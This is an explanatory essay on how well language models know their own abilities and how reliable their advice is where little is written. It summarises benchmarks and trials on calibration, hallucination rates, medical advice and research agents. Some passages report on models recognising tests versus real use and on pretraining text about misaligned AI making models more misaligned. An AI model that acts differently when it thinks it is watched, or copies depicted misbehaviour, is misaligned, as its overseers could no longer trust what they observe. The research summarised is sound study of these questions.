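*Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test of situational awareness, the Situational Awareness Dataset. Its more than 13,000 questions test whether a model can, for example, recognise its own writing, predict its own behaviour, or tell a developer's test from real use. The best model in the team's later summary, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 54%. Guessing would give 27.4%, and the researchers estimated a very good score at 90.7%.

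Those models are now several generations old. But the team also found that a model's general knowledge only partly predicted its score, and that chatbots did better than models that had only been pretrained. Both results make sense if models learn about themselves mainly from what developers add after pretraining.

A model may also be able to state a fact about itself but fail to apply it. Laine (2023) used an earlier version of the test, described in *Towards a Situational Awareness Benchmark for LLMs*, to ask models how they could and couldn't influence the world. Telling a model that it was a language model raised its score by 9 to 21 percentage points. Chatbots can generally state this fact when asked, so the reminder probably helped them apply it.

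Barkan (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at tasks, and every model was overconfident. If models took their expectations from text about weaker systems, they should have underestimated themselves instead. Most models could still distinguish likely successes from likely failures better than chance. For example, a model might give itself a 90% chance on easy tasks and 70% on hard ones, then succeed at 60% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones. It would be far too optimistic about both but right about which were harder.

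Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling the two apart, although Claude models showed some improvement. Models that reason before answering did no better than others on long tasks, and several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through the steps.

Barkan also gave models a choice of whether to attempt tasks when failure was costly. Their decisions were roughly rational given the chances they had estimated, but those estimates were too high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success earns £100 and failure costs £200. A model that puts its chance of success at 80% should accept the task, because it expects to gain:

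0.8 × £100 − 0.2 × £200 = £40

If its real chance is 50%, it will lose money on average:

0.5 × £100 − 0.5 × £200 = −£50

After seeing their own failures, some models became less overconfident and made much better decisions, while others continued to overestimate their chances of success. As a remedy, feedback from attempts has an advantage over published text because it describes the model that has to do the task.

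*Mirage of Mastery* (2025) suggests that models are overconfident because they remember solutions they have read. When the researchers slightly changed tasks that a model had considered feasible, the model changed its judgement in more than 45% of cases. This is good evidence that the judgements were unstable, but weaker evidence of overconfidence, since the model could have been right the first time and too pessimistic the second.

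Reporting bias could also contribute to overconfidence. People who write about solving a problem usually leave out the failed attempts, just as researchers leave some experiments unpublished, so a model could learn to underestimate how often attempts fail. This is only a possible explanation, because neither study compares models' confidence with how often people report failure.

Models have some knowledge of their own behaviour. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes work by Ackerman in which models could sometimes predict their own answers. It also cites a study by Hwang and colleagues in which models that reasoned better were no better at judging how difficult a reading task was.

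### How long will the work take?

Models may also misjudge how fast they work. Published estimates of how long it takes to rewrite a program or review a set of papers are nearly all for people doing the work. A model that relies on these estimates might predict two weeks for a job it could finish in an hour. It also can't tell how long it has been working unless software gives it the time.

This predicts that models will overestimate how long their own work takes, even though they are optimistic about whether it will succeed. Barkan measured only forecasts of success, so the prediction about time remains a hypothesis. A fairly simple test would be to ask a model how long a task will take, time the work, and check whether the model's forecasts improve after it sees the results.

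### Text about AI can change how a model behaves

Text about other AI systems could affect what a model does as well as what it expects. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI. They studied the effect on alignment, which roughly means whether an AI system behaves as its developers and users intend.

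Adding more artificial documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more misaligned, while adding more documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

Because the researchers controlled the training text, this is strong evidence that such text can cause the behaviour. It is weaker evidence about how much the ordinary web affects a leading chatbot, because the models were small and the researchers used artificial documents and deliberately increased their frequency. Leading developers also do far more training after pretraining.

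Misbehaving AI makes a better story than obedient AI, so reporting bias may lead news reports, novels and research papers to describe misbehaviour much more often than it happens. A model trained on no text about itself could take those descriptions as a guide to its own behaviour. Tice and colleagues recommend that developers consider alignment during pretraining as well as afterwards, and their results suggest that adding text about well-behaved AI is one way to do this.

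## When can a model be relied on for advice where little is written?

A chatbot can write as fluently about a rare illness as about the common cold, even if it was trained on very little text about the rare one, so someone asking for advice can't tell from an answer's style how much text it is based on. The main danger is that a confident answer may be based on almost no text, or on plenty of text about something slightly different.

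Missing information is harder to notice when much has been written about a general problem but little about the particular case. The web has many pages about damp walls, but probably none about the wall that somebody wants to repair. A model can give the standard advice about damp without any sign that a decisive fact about that wall is missing.

### How accuracy depends on the amount of text

Early evidence that models do worse on facts found in few documents came from trivia questions. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where the poet Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when there were around ten such documents and over 55%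 when there were around 10,000.

The counts are rough. The researchers read a sample of 300 documents and found that only a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

Questions about obscure facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for some questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many documents, but hardly changed on those with few, because the model had mostly got them wrong already. This is good evidence that the documents had produced the correct answers.

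When the name in a question and the name in its answer appeared together fewer than five times, the number of documents that mentioned only one of them no longer predicted accuracy. A model trained on many documents about Dante may therefore still get a particular fact about him wrong, so choosing a well-covered topic gives a user little protection against errors.

Gathering text from other places wouldn't have helped much either. Kandpal and colleagues compared five collections of text and found that facts rare in one were usually rare in the others, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. They estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters, over 5,000 times as many as BLOOM, to do well on the rarest facts. That forecast now looks much too pessimistic, since Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest recent models had stored nearly all of the Wikipedia facts they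 tested. Letting the model look up a relevant document was more promising, but this works only if somebody has written one.

### Can a model tell when it is guessing?

A model with little information about a subject can still be safe to rely on for advice if its answers make that limit clear. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are correct. A simpler test is whether the model answers at all when it lacks the information.

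Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of this kind, with factual questions on law, health, business, software engineering and other subjects. It deducts marks for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, also uses it to calculate a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

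One measure of reliability is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it can't give a correct one. In autumn 2026, this rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks that model second for the number of correct answers. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of 8%, so even a model with little knowledge can decline to answer instead of guessing.

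Claude Fable 5.2 got the most questions right, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it must have got about 12% wrong. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 57% of the questions it didn't get right.

These figures don't measure guessing exactly, because a lucky guess counts as a correct answer, and a false answer in which the model has high confidence isn't a guess.

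Developers can apparently change this behaviour without teaching a model much more. On an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. The best models' net scores have also risen, from just above zero when Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test to 67. That rise understates the improvement, because the firm has since removed questions that had become too easy.

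The same habit of guessing does more harm where a model knows less. Suppose a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly and gives wrong answers to a share *h* of the rest. Ignoring partial answers, the share of its answers that are wrong is:

(1 − a) × h / (a + (1 − a) × h)

The table combines each of three figures with the 4% and 59% rates: Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy and the two BLOOM figures for common and rare facts.

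| Questions the model gets right | Answers that are wrong, 4% rate | Answers that are wrong, 59% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 1% | 14% |
| 55% | 3% | 33% |
| 25% | 11% | 64% |

At the higher rate, a user who moves from a well-documented subject to a poorly documented one goes from getting mostly right answers to mostly wrong ones. The calculation assumes that a model guesses as readily on obscure subjects as on familiar ones. If the model declines to answer more often on the obscure ones, the bottom row overstates how often it is wrong.

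All of these questions are about written facts, because a benchmark needs an answer key. It may be harder for a model to detect that an unwritten fact is missing. A question about an obscure birthday names the missing fact, but a question about how to treat a damp wall doesn't mention that the answer depends on whether a gutter is leaking, and the model has a ready answer without that fact. A model could therefore be well calibrated about birthdays and still give advice that overlooks the gutter.

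OpenEstimate came closer to testing unwritten facts because it asked for averages that probably nobody had published, although somebody had collected the data behind them. A more direct test would use questions from builders or nurses about things they know from their own workplaces. Researchers could mix these with equally difficult questions whose answers are documented, then check whether a model declines or asks for more information more often when the answer is undocumented.

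### When good answers don't reach the person asking

Even an accurate model may not help someone make a better decision. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants imagined having the symptoms described in a written scenario, then decided how urgently to seek care and listed the medical conditions they considered. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

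The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the last group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage for the chatbot groups.

| Stage | At least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
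| The model reads the whole scenario | 95% |
| The model mentions it while talking to a participant | 66–73% |
| The participant lists it at the end | under 35% |

Participants who used chatbots were less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition (the control group's odds were 1.76 times as high). The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care, which chatbot users did less than 45% of the time.

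Bean and colleagues blame poor communication by both participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations they read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate than the suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. When two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

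Sparse training text can't explain these results, because the scenarios covered common conditions and the models did well when given the whole case. The facts the models lacked were in the participant's scenario. Doctors interview patients partly because patients don't know which symptoms matter, and a chatbot that waits for patients to mention those symptoms may never receive that information.

This also makes exam scores a poor guide to how useful a model will be, because exam questions already include the facts needed to answer them. In the trial, scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model, and simulated patients did better than real participants. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, argued that AI systems need testing with real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials (University of Oxford, 2026).

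The trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking questions. The participants were also not ill. Someone with a real headache could answer questions that the scenario didn't cover, but might also be too frightened to describe the pain well.

### Practical work in a laboratory

A trial of laboratory work also found little benefit from language models, and here missing know-how is a more plausible cause. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Four of the 77 people with models completed the main series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them.

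The difference between the groups was small and could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't show that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times.

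Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that people may learn hands-on skills better from a demonstration than from text, which would resemble the difficulty models had with machining. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. However, the researchers had expected one task to be difficult because it relies on such skills, and it turned out to be easier than they expected, even for people without models.

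The other explanation is that novices don't know what to ask or can't recognise a wrong answer. An expert can reject a bad suggestion and ask a better question, while a novice may spend days following it. More practice with chatbots might help, but it wouldn't supply know-how that the model lacks. The trial can't show how much each problem contributed.

### Research questions with no published answer

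Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested models on questions whose answers nobody had published. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers about AI. (An agent is a model that can carry out a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser.) Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

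The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the original authors scored the agents' papers two and one out of six, both clear rejections. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors', then abandoned them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent tried a few methods without success and concluded that no method of that kind could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

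Kirgis and colleagues blame the agents' poor judgement about what makes research publishable, lack of creativity when a design failed, reluctance to start again, poor use of time and money, and tendency to forget instructions. Some of them think the underlying cause is a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into an early belief.

The faults in the agents' drafts might have come partly from a lack of know-how that researchers rarely write down. Papers describe the experiments that researchers kept, but seldom explain how they decided that a failed test had been too small to trust. But automated reviews of the drafts listed many of the same problems as the human experts did, mixed in with minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They had the right information but didn't give it the right weight, as also happens with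 hidden constraints in everyday problems.

The agents also misjudged how much they could do in the time available. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues think that models misjudge their own speed because they learned from text about slower human workers, but an agent may also give up early for other reasons. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made the opposite mistake and spent its whole budget in just over two days.

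Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The researchers disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The result is stronger evidence that these agents failed at these projects than that agents in general can't do research, and newer models may do better.

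### Five questions about a damp wall

In all three studies, the models had plenty of general knowledge, but success also depended on something else, such as a symptom the user hadn't mentioned or a judgement about a failed experiment. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model's advice can look for such gaps by asking:

1. Which facts decide the answer, and has anyone written them down?
2. Who has those facts?
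3. Does the model ask for them?
4. How soon would a mistake show?
5. Could anyone undo it?

Suppose the owner of a 150-year-old brick house finds a damp patch at the foot of a wall and asks a chatbot whether to coat the wall with a waterproof sealant. The answer depends on why the wall is wet. Books and websites list the usual causes, such as a leaking gutter, a broken pipe or soil piled against the bricks, but they don't show which one applies to this house.

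The web may also contain more text supporting some answers than others. Firms that sell damp treatments have a reason to write about them, while few people would write about a wall that dried out after they cleared a gutter. This is plausible but speculative, and a model could still have learned from building guides that owners should find the cause of damp before treating it.

The owner can find some of the missing facts by going outside when it rains. A previous owner might know that somebody raised the path, and a builder who has opened other walls in the street might know what is behind the brick. Nearly all of this knowledge is undocumented rather than tacit, so asking the right person should be enough.

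A reply that recommends a sealant without asking about gutters, pipes or ground level has skipped the decisive step. A list of questions is a better sign, but a model can produce questions routinely and then give advice that doesn't take the answers into account. As with the gift card at the car wash, the owner can check by starting a new conversation with one detail changed, such as a sound gutter instead of a leaking one, and seeing whether the advice changes.

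The last two questions are about the action rather than the model, so suggestions from the same conversation can deserve very different amounts of trust.

| Suggestion | When a mistake would show | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the gutter | After the next few heavy rains | Nothing to undo |
| Move soil away from the wall | Within months | Easy |
| Coat the wall with sealant | Perhaps after years, if trapped moisture causes rot | Difficult, and may damage the brick |

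The owner can safely follow the first suggestion even if the model is only guessing. For the third, it may be worth paying a surveyor first. If the surveyor would always spot a mistake, this is worthwhile when:

p × L > C

A survey that would catch any mistake is worth paying for when the chance that the model's advice is wrong, multiplied by the owner's loss from following wrong advice, is more than the survey costs. With invented figures of £6,000 for the loss and £300 for the survey, the owner should pay for the survey unless the chance of a mistake is below 5%. If a surveyor would catch only half of the mistakes, the threshold rises to 10%. A mistake about clearing the gutter might cost £50, so a £300 survey would never be worth it.

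A model's stated confidence is of limited help. To justify skipping the survey, the owner would need to know that the model's answers about this kind of wall are right at least 95% of the time when its stated confidence is 95%, and a benchmark of written facts can't show that.

On a hospital ward, a wrong dose may show its effects within minutes but do permanent harm, so a quick warning is less useful than it is with a gutter. The decisive fact may be something a nurse noticed during the night and hasn't yet added to the patient's record. A model reading the record would have no sign that anything was missing.

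### Compared with what other help?

Human advisers make mistakes too. A damp specialist mostly sees houses whose owners were worried enough to call, so they could easily overestimate how often damp is serious. A specialist who also sells treatments has a financial reason to recommend one.

Experts, too, can be badly wrong about unfamiliar situations. Before the results of the laboratory trial were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. The actual rates were 5% and 7%. In the research experiment, nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey expected the agents to get stuck on engineering problems, but the agents solved them.

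A model may do better than a professional when the relevant facts are already written down. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who used a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis problems than doctors who didn't, and both groups did worse than the model alone. This is a good reason to consult a model about a written case, but a weaker reason to prefer one for a patient whose symptoms nobody has recorded yet.

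A model should therefore be compared with the help a person could actually get. The medical trial did this for people at home with an internet connection, and the chatbots of 2024 gave them no advantage. But most people in every group chose the wrong level of care, so searching the web didn't work well either. The trial didn't compare chatbots with seeing a doctor or with having no source of information. A model no better than a search engine could still be useful to someone who would otherwise have to guess.

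A knowledgeable person, where one is available, has two advantages over a model that average accuracy doesn't measure. First, a builder who visits the house can feel the wall, look behind a cupboard and notice something the owner wouldn't have thought to mention. Second, different builders make somewhat different mistakes, so one may catch another's error. A model may give many owners with similar walls the same wrong answer, so asking it again is a poor substitute for asking a second builder.
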